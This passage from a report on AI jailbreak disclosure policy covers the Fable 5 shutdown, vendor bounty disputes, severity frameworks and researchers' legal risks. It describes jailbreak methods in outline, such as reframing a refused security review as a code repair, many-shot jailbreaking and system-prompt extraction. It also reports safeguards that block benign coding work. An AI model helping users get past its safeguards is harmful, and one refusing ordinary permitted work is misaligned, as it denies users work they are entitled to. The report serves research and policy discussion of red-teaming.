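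*Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure policy, lists how companies responded to Wiz's report of the flaw. Amazon and Cursor fixed their assistants and assigned catalog numbers to the flaw. Google fixed its assistant, but its catalog number was still pending. Augment and Windsurf had not finished. Anthropic disputed that the finding was a vulnerability, although it had added a relevant warning to Claude Code in February, nine days before Wiz's report arrived.

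They disagreed about whose mistake it is when somebody approves a misleading request. Anthropic's bounty terms put the responsibility on the user in a related case. If people let Claude Code edit files without asking, Anthropic does not count it as a flaw when other software then runs those files. That is reasonable when someone has deliberately turned off permission requests. But the case is different when someone reads a request and approves it, because a request protects people only if it accurately describes what they are permitting. Wiz therefore seems to have had the better argument.

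The dispute also makes it harder to decide when to publish. When one company calls a finding intended behavior, the finder has no fix to wait for from that company, but customers of the other companies may still need time to update. Payment can also be uncertain. In its May terms, Anthropic said it was preparing a broader fix for ways around Claude Code's permission requests and would probably close new reports about them as duplicates. It pays only for the first report of a flaw, so someone who found a new way around the requests that month might have earned nothing.

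### How companies publish their own attacks

Researchers at AI companies also attack models, including their competitors', and they have more freedom to decide when to publish. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that they could make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which included the method, 90 days later on November 28. They took the 90-day deadline from software security, and the publication date did not depend on OpenAI's written permission.

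A deadline for one company is less useful when many companies share a weakness. In April 2024 Anthropic published its research on many-shot jailbreaking, a technique that exploits models' ability to process very long inputs. It had already briefed other developers in confidence and introduced defenses in its own products. It published partly to get more researchers working on a solution.

Anthropic's staff knew whom to contact at rival companies, but few amateurs do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now also have an agreement to share information about such weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

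More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for the flaws they find in other people's software. OpenAI announced its policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025), expecting such disclosures to become necessary as AI grew more capable. Anthropic's principles, in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, also address the volume of reports that had overwhelmed volunteer projects such as curl. Anthropic aims to have a person review each report, to suggest a fix where possible and to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them.

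The September version of OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to check every finding before OpenAI reports it privately. OpenAI usually publishes only with the software maker's consent, but it commits to no timetable. It may publish without consent in several cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the maker doesn't answer or act diligently enough. It generally stays out of other companies' bug bounties, and so avoids agreeing to their terms.

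Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty have no comparable right to publish if OpenAI fails to act. The difference is partly justified, because the outbound policy covers ordinary software flaws and a published biological jailbreak could do far more harm. But OpenAI's exceptions largely protect it from being ignored, and people who report jailbreaks need that protection too.

OpenAI has shown that a company can disclose a dangerous jailbreak without explaining how to repeat it. On July 9, 2026, the day it announced the permanent biology program, it released GPT-5.6 to the public with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. *Policy Pulse* reports that OpenAI disclosed in the card that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours.

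## What did the Fable 5 shutdown show about disputed jailbreaks?

OpenAI did not dispute that the UK institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 worked. A month earlier, Anthropic and the US government had disagreed about whether a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards was dangerous, and the dispute kept the model offline for almost three weeks.

### From release to return

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations look for flaws in important software before criminals find them. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's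 Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic said the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic said at launch that full resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any model. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's launch documents on a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute needed hours to make the jailbreak work in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer tasks. Anthropic evidently did not count it as universal.

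Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 with methods that used several AI agents, and posted screenshots on topics including hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied the claim. The company said Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the classifiers, which run separately. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. (Opus 4.8, which answers blocked requests, may have produced the first group.) The alleged system prompt mattered less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat revealing them as a security risk.

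That same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get help that the safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about an unrelated subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

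Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and described the reason only as a national security threat. An official said the two sides had already talked for hours that morning. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

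Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan say the order was the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

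Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) found its first changes inadequate. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

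### Which finding led to the order?

Pliny's posts were public, but almost nobody outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had read Amazon's report, so outsiders could easily connect the posts with the order. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated as fact that the model's restrictions had failed within days, and a commenter there credited Pliny. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that claims by Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher" had alarmed the administration. That researcher could well be Pliny.

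Officials' own accounts point to Amazon, not to a pseudonymous jailbreaker on X. On the day of the order, one official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Commerce Department had acted after "another company" claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. (Other accounts say Fable, which is compatible because getting past Fable's safeguards gives access to Mythos's abilities.) Sacks credited a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government.

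The finding's content also matches Amazon's work. That night, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it understood the government had received one potential jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Pliny's screenshots covered a much wider range of subjects. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) named the Amazon report.

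Amazon's report was probably not the only cause. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, though it's unclear what they said. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Pliny's posts may have added to the alarm, but there is little evidence that they caused the order.

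The finding that most likely prompted the shutdown came from Amazon, which had told the developer first and posted nothing in public. It had that effect largely because Amazon's chief executive could reach the Treasury Secretary the same day, which few independent researchers could do. Pliny's fear in July that publishing another jailbreak would bring "more model bans" was understandable, but the events of June are only weak evidence for it.

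### How serious was Amazon's finding?

The fullest outside account of Amazon's test is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist, wrote it after Anthropic privately gave her the report. She writes that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs.

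Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. People who defend software need to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and she argues that no developer could remove a model's ability to help with this without making it worse at defense.

According to Anthropic's account, the model in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which sounds more alarming. The two accounts may describe the same output, because a script that checks a repair often has to try the attack. That overlap is one reason people can disagree about whether the same result helps attackers or defenders.

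To judge the danger, Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't given anyone an ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter calling for an end to the controls.

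Officials were more concerned about what the model could do without its safeguards. Sacks argued that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. Another official told Axios that because other companies' models fell short of Mythos, the administration did not regard them as national security threats. On this view, it matters little that the researchers found only easy flaws, since an attacker might use the same approach to find hard ones.

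Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's outputs were harmless, but they only partly address the officials' worry. The researchers used known and planted flaws, and a weaker model's success with those doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with a flaw that only Mythos could find. A better test would have applied the same technique to such flaws and checked whether it triggered the classifiers. The government ran its own tests, but the officials who described them to reporters gave no results. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

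The witnesses also had interests in the dispute. Anthropic was defending its product, and it chose Moussouris as a reader, although she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and she acknowledged that her colleagues had signed the open letter without reading the report. If the technique was as ordinary as she said, keeping the report private protected very little and stopped other experts from checking either side's claims.

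### What did the new classifier cost?

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behavior Amazon had reported, and says it stops that technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four groups: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. It wants to block the first two, but a classifier can't always tell them from the others, so Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones too. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique only got requests in this margin past the classifier, and those requests are unlikely to do harm.

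In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects to the repair. She argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that most organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government doesn't single them out.

The closest thing to a measurement of how safeguards affect ordinary work comes from a later model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's post, discusses the results Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to anti-hacking safeguards that activated on tasks involving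 no hacking. This shows that safeguards can noticeably worsen results even for people who have nothing to do with security, though it doesn't measure the effect of the July classifier.

The benefit to the public is less clear. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For flaws as easy as Amazon's, the classifier therefore withholds little from attackers or defenders. It would help mainly if the same technique could also have gotten Fable 5 to do harder work, and Anthropic and the officials disagreed about whether it could.

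### A scale for severity

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been so hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In early July, it published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The framework rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, which Anthropic also calls uplift.
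- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn the technique into an attack, once they have it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique in the first place.

The person rating the jailbreak adds the four scores, and a table converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If we write the scores as G, B, W and D, in the order above, the rule is:

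- if G = 0, the level is CJS-0 and scoring stops
- if G > 0, the sum G + B + W + D sets a provisional level
- the final level can be higher than the provisional level, but never lower

A rater might raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak exposed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could fix the jailbreak soon.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find Log4Shell when no other tool can, so the jailbreaks are severe. In a third case, someone does the same with a model today. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0.

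If Anthropic's tests are conclusive, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to repeat. If the technique could reach abilities unique to Mythos, the rating would be much higher. The scale gives the two sides common terms, but they would still have to agree on the tests that determine the capability gain score. Anthropic also drafted a rule that favored its own position in a dispute it had just been through, but the rule is sensible because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that only reproduces what free tools can do.

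### How publishing changes the score

CNAS had proposed a similar set of criteria on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The two proposals overlap as follows:

| What the rater considers | Anthropic's CJS draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much the output adds to an attacker's abilities | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Universality |
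| Whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task | No separate score | Depth |
| How much skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, while CNAS's criteria apply to any dangerous subject. CNAS's depth criterion is useful for judging jailbreaks of agents, because a jailbreak that survives a long task can help with much more than one that gets a single answer. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it, though it doesn't offer a formula for the rating. In June, this would have provided an independent check on Anthropic's most important evidence. But CNAS wants the same process to authorize public disclosure, and it's unclear what this would mean for someone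 who posts a jailbreak without asking.

In both proposals, publishing a jailbreak can by itself raise its severity score. Anthropic gives a public technique the full score for discoverability, and gives zero to one that takes months of specialist work to find or that a "trusted reporter" keeps confidential. For illustration, suppose that every criterion runs from 0 to 4 and that a secret jailbreak scores 2 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 7. If the finder posts it on X, the total rises to 11, although the model and the technique haven't changed.

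The amount of detail in the post should matter too. CNAS ranks an openly published prompt above an openly published technique, because more people can use a prompt immediately. Anthropic's draft gives any public technique the top score, so a finder would not lower the score by describing a jailbreak in general terms and leaving out the wording.

Adding the scores can also produce odd results. On the same illustrative scale, a secret jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and a discoverability of 0 would score one point lower than a public one with a capability gain of 1 and a discoverability of 4, if the other two scores matched. Most people would worry more about the secret one if it leaked. Anthropic's rule lets a rater raise that jailbreak's level, but this depends on the rater's judgment, and a company rating a flaw in its own product has a reason not to raise it.

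Publishing a jailbreak doesn't always raise its severity score. If Anthropic was right that Pliny's outputs contained only public information, the capability gain was zero and the posts stayed at CJS-0 no matter how many people read them. A dangerous jailbreak can also become less severe while its finder waits to publish, because other tools may become as capable as the jailbroken model. Moussouris expected many foreign and freely downloadable models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Once they do, an attacker gains little by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get the same help.

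The industry has continued to work on a common scale for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

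## What legal risks does an independent researcher run?

The export control order that took Fable 5 offline applied to Anthropic, not to the people who had found a way around its safeguards. For independent researchers who test AI products, the most common risk is losing an account. Lawsuits are rare and prosecutions are rarer, but defending against even an unsuccessful lawsuit can cost an amateur more than most bug bounties pay.

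Nobody publishes counts of such cases, so the likelihoods below are rough judgments based on the known ones. They apply to someone in the United States who tests an AI product in good faith through their own account.

| Risk | Who can act | How likely | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The developer | Common enough to plan for | Many harmful requests, automated testing |
| Suit for breach of contract | The developer | Low | Breaking an NDA |
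| Hacking charge | Prosecutors | Very low | Entering other people's accounts, using stolen passwords |
| Copyright claim for bypassing protections | The copyright owner or the company | Very low for prompts | Breaking encryption or copy protection |
| Trade secret suit | Whoever owns the secret | Low | A past job or contract that gave access to it |
| Liability for content | Prosecutors or people harmed | Low for most subjects, high for a few | Sexual images of children, weapon instructions, lies about real people |

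### Bans and broken contracts

A developer can ban a user without going to court, and a tester's requests look much like a criminal's. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him without a refund after he reported his first results, and banned him again after he opened a new account and reported more. Southen still published the findings with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in January 2024. But a researcher who loses access can't check whether a fix works, and may also lose an account they need for their job.

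The same conduct usually breaches the terms of service, so in theory the company could also sue. It seldom has much reason to, because it would normally have to prove a loss, and a case against a hobbyist who found a real flaw would attract bad publicity. Someone who publishes after signing a bounty program's NDA is at greater legal risk.

The people companies do sue tend to be quite different from independent researchers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to enter its AI image service, bypass the safeguards and sell access to others. Its claims included some under computer crime and copyright law, so a company can bring both kinds against people who bypass safeguards. But the theft and resale made that case much easier to bring than one against somebody who posts a prompt they tried on their own account.

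### Computer crime law in the United States

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. A company can also sue under the act, though it usually must have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

For decades it was unclear whether breaking a website's rules counted as unauthorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because a person exceeds their access by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them, not by using an open part for a bad purpose. The court did not decide whether a written rule can close part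 of a computer or whether that takes a technical barrier.

That distinction mostly favors jailbreakers. A user with a valid account is allowed to send text to the model, and a jailbreak changes the model's answers without letting the user into anyone else's files. A company could argue that its safeguards are a technical barrier that the user bypassed. This argument seems weak for an ordinary chatbot, but it is stronger if the attack exposes other customers' data or gives the user control of the company's servers. Hacktron's entry into OpenAI employees' accounts was much closer to what Congress meant to forbid. A prompt injection left on a public page is also risky, because it may take over the assistants of people who never agreed to a test.

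Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon with the customer's own login, although Amazon forbids this. According to *Policy Pulse*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that an agent acting for an account holder should have the same authorization as that person, but he concedes that existing decisions don't resolve the case. The case was on appeal in July 2026, and a ruling for Amazon could increase the risk for researchers who use an agent for testing on a site that bans agents.

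In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Somebody who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

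This policy makes a federal prosecution of an honest tester unlikely, but it is only an instruction to prosecutors that the department can withdraw. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It covers *security* flaws, so it clearly protects a test of whether a stranger can read a user's email but may not protect a test of whether a chatbot gives racist hiring advice.

Fear of these laws can stop research that turns out to be legal. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who wanted to create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination sued in 2016 to establish that doing so would not be a crime. In 2020 a federal judge agreed that merely breaking a site's terms was not criminal under the CFAA. The bug bounty company HackerOne (2024) cited the case when it asked the Copyright Office to protect AI research, and warned that copyright law could similarly discourage testers.

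### The copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Software is also copyrighted, so researchers who bypass access controls to study a program may violate section 1201 even if they copy nothing.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not interfere with lawful uses in the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). An exemption for good-faith security research already exists. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for another covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for bias and other harmful output. Shayne Longpre, who later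 co-wrote the proposal on reporting AI flaws, spoke in support at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024).

In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to grant the exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) covers the decision. The researchers had described terms of service that forbade testing and companies that banned testers. The office refused because these obstacles, though real, came from companies' control over their own services rather than from the law against breaking digital locks. Even with an exemption, Midjourney could still have banned Southen.

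According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, an official named Wilson said the office had not judged the value of the research, which "simply was not within the scope of 1201".

The refusal also helped the researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office concluded that jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and opening a new account do not by themselves violate section 1201. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, called the outcome *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The office's conclusion probably helps most amateurs more than an exemption would have, because they use only prompts, and an exemption would have come with conditions and needed renewal every three years. But the office's reading doesn't bind the courts, and breaking encryption to study a model for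 purposes other than security probably remains illegal.

Courts don't automatically accept broad claims under section 1201 either. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's suit under that section against SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, though Google may file it again, according to Masnick and Dark Helmet in *dmca 1201*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts.

The next round opened in June 2026, and petitions were due on August 24. On October 28 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the contested one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026), so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030. Supporters of new or broader exemptions must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies due on March 22.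 Anyone who wants an exemption for AI research will still have to answer the 2024 objection by naming a technical lock that blocks the work, and even a successful petition would not help before October 2027.

### Britain and Portugal

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, knowingly accessing a computer without authorization can lead to two years in prison, and the act has no defense for people who do it to improve security. Supplying a program while believing that somebody is likely to use it for such a crime is a separate offense, which can apply to posting an exploit in a public repository.

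Ministers have been reviewing the act since 2021. A cybersecurity bill was moving through Parliament in July 2026, but *Policy Pulse* warned researchers that it was not the reform they had asked for, since it deals with the resilience of important services. The government plans to put a defense for researchers in a separate National Security Bill.

That defense would leave out nearly everyone discussed here. *Policy Pulse*, citing the news site The Record, describes a plan that covers only British nationals who hold an active chartered accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals (roughly 0.4%) would qualify. They could scan internet-facing systems but would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming it or judging how serious it was. The plan also excludes using automated tools, bug bounty work and writing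 proofs of concept.

Jen Ellis, of a fund that helps researchers pay for legal defense, objected that this would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government has some reason to want to check who is testing, because an intruder caught in a hospital's network could otherwise claim to be doing research. But accreditation is a poor way to tell researchers from intruders, since a careless professional can do more damage than a careful amateur. The ban on confirming a flaw would also leave companies with more reports that might be wrong, which is what overwhelmed the maintainers of curl and PHP.

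Portugal judges the conduct instead of the person. A decree-law published in December 2025 added a protection to its cybercrime law that people can use without any accreditation. They must:

- aim only to find flaws they did not create, and to improve security by reporting them
- seek no financial gain beyond normal pay for their work
- do no more than they need to, without disrupting the service or damaging data
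- avoid certain methods, including phishing, stealing passwords and installing malware
- report promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center
- keep any data they obtain confidential, and delete it within ten days of the repair

An amateur could satisfy all of these conditions. The law helps less with publishing, because the deletion rule may remove evidence a researcher would need if the company later denied the flaw. Lawmakers also had security flaws in mind, so it is unclear whether a jailbreak that only produces a dangerous answer would count. And the law does not protect a researcher in Lisbon from a lawsuit in California.

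### Who else can stop publication?

A third party can force researchers to take down their work, though researchers usually worry about the company whose product they have broken. On June 18, 2026, a security firm called Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for iPhones with Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The flaw is in code that Apple builds permanently into the chip, so no update can fix phones it has already sold.

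Magnet Forensics sued on July 7, but Apple did not. Magnet and Paradigm Shift develop iPhone hacking tools for government customers such as the police, according to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026). Magnet said that Mario Del Gaudio, a former contractor, had worked on the same capability for Magnet and was directly linked to the publication. 9to5Mac reported that Magnet also accused Paradigm Shift of ignoring several demands to remove the article and code. Paradigm Shift maintains that the research was independent.

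After a hearing on July 16, a federal judge in Georgia found that Magnet was likely to win on its trade secret and contract claims. She ordered Paradigm Shift and Del Gaudio to take down the article, the code and the technical description by the end of July 23. Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that the exploit went offline.

The court had not finally decided whether anybody stole a secret. By the deadline, the material had been public for 35 days, so other people had time to copy it. The order probably did little to restore secrecy, but the publisher still lost its article before a trial.

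An amateur who has only used a chatbot as an ordinary customer is much safer from a trade secret claim. US law allows people to discover a trade secret independently or by taking apart a product they obtained lawfully, although a contract may forbid taking the product apart. The risk is higher for someone who used to work for an AI company, tested a model before release or received details in confidence from another researcher.

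Extracting a system prompt through prompt injection may expose a researcher to a trade secret claim. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. OpenEvidence called the prompt a trade secret. A hobbyist who posts a system prompt is a less attractive target than a competitor, but could face the same argument.

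### When the content itself is illegal

Some model outputs, most clearly sexual imagery of children, are illegal to produce or keep, whatever the researcher's intentions. A person who gets an image generator to make such imagery has probably committed a crime, and sending it to the developer as proof may be another. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting approved organizations test whether models can generate it, but this would not cover amateurs, who should not attempt such tests.

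Countries treat weapons instructions differently. In the US, distributing instructions for a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction is a federal crime if the person intends someone to use them for a violent crime or knows that a recipient plans to. An honest demonstration would rarely meet that test. British law is stricter. Merely recording information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offense without a reasonable excuse, so a researcher in London runs a legal risk just by saving a chatbot's full answer about explosives. Parliament has named journalism and academic research as examples of a reasonable excuse. An unaffiliated researcher can offer a different excuse, but it is less certain that a court will accept it.

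Poisoning demonstrations carry a different risk because they expose strangers to false statements. A false claim about a real person may be defamatory, and someone who takes a false dose could sue. Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax avoided most of this risk.

### What can a safe harbor promise?

The best-known proposal to protect AI testers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and 21 co-authors, including Southen. They asked AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbor for research that follows a company's disclosure rules, and to a "technical safe harbor" that would protect researchers' accounts from bans.

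The second commitment matters more day to day, but it is harder to keep because a company can't let every user who claims to be a researcher ask about nerve gas. The paper suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide whose accounts to protect, and that banned researchers get a fair and independent appeal. Relying on outside bodies would work well for a doctoral student but not for an amateur with no institution to vouch for them, while a good appeals process would help both.

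Their evidence that fear had discouraged research came from company policies and individual cases, including bans such as Southen's. They compared the rules of seven developers and found that existing protections mostly covered security research, not tests for harmful answers. This evidence shows that the threat was real but not how much research it prevented, and they did not survey people who had given up on a project. Several co-authors also do this kind of testing and would benefit from the change. Still, more than 100 researchers signed a letter supporting the proposal, which suggests that the worry went well beyond a few unlucky people.

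In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe harbor for AI research, a standard text that companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, to take no legal action over it and to waive any of their terms that conflict with such testing. They also promise to support the researcher if someone else sues over authorized work. The safe harbor covers testing for harmful answers, which fills the gap that Longpre and colleagues had found. But it protects researchers only when they test systems owned or controlled by a company that has adopted it.

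A company can waive its own contract terms in a safe harbor, as HackerOne's text requires. *Policy Pulse* therefore went slightly too far when it argued, after the usbliter8 order, that existing safe harbors protect researchers from claims under anti-hacking laws but not from trade secret or contract claims. But a company can't waive another company's rights. Even if Apple had promised Paradigm Shift full protection, Magnet could still have sued.

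The same limit applies when one company's product runs on another company's software. OpenAI could forgive what Hacktron did to OpenAI's systems, but it couldn't authorize an attack on Discourse, the company that supplied its forum. A developer also can't stop a prosecutor or make illegal images legal. The developer usually decides whether a tester acted in good faith, so its promise is least certain when a finding embarrasses it and the researcher wants to publish anyway.

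## Do public demonstrations lead to better defenses?

Researchers who publish despite the legal risks usually believe that publishing makes AI systems safer. A public demonstration could embarrass a developer into fixing a flaw it would otherwise have ignored. It could supply examples for training a model or a filter to resist similar attacks. It could warn users and alert other developers whose models have the same weakness. It could also give other researchers something to study.

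But developers also learn about flaws from private reports and from their own monitoring, so a repair that follows a public post might have happened anyway. The four benefits differ in how much has to be public:

| Benefit | What has to be public | What a private report can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the developer | That a flaw exists and remains unfixed; sometimes the threat of publishing is enough | Little, unless the finder sets a deadline or has other leverage |
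| Training material | Nothing, if the developer has the examples | Everything, if it includes the exact prompt |
| Warning | For users, what the attack can do | Reach rival developers, if the finder knows whom to contact |
| Shared research | The technique, and often the exact prompts | Little, except for researchers who get special access |

Only shared research clearly depends on publishing an attack's full details. People who have connected an assistant to their email can disconnect it once they know that hidden text can hijack it. They don't need to see the text. Users of an ordinary chatbot gain less from a warning about a jailbreak, because they have nothing to install or switch off.

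### Pressure on software companies

The best evidence on pressure comes from ordinary software, where researchers can often tell when a company first learned of a flaw and when it released a patch. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which hosted the Bugtraq mailing list. They estimated how likely a company was to release a patch on any given day if it hadn't already, and how much that chance changed when the flaw was public. The companies knew about the flaws either way, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of publication.

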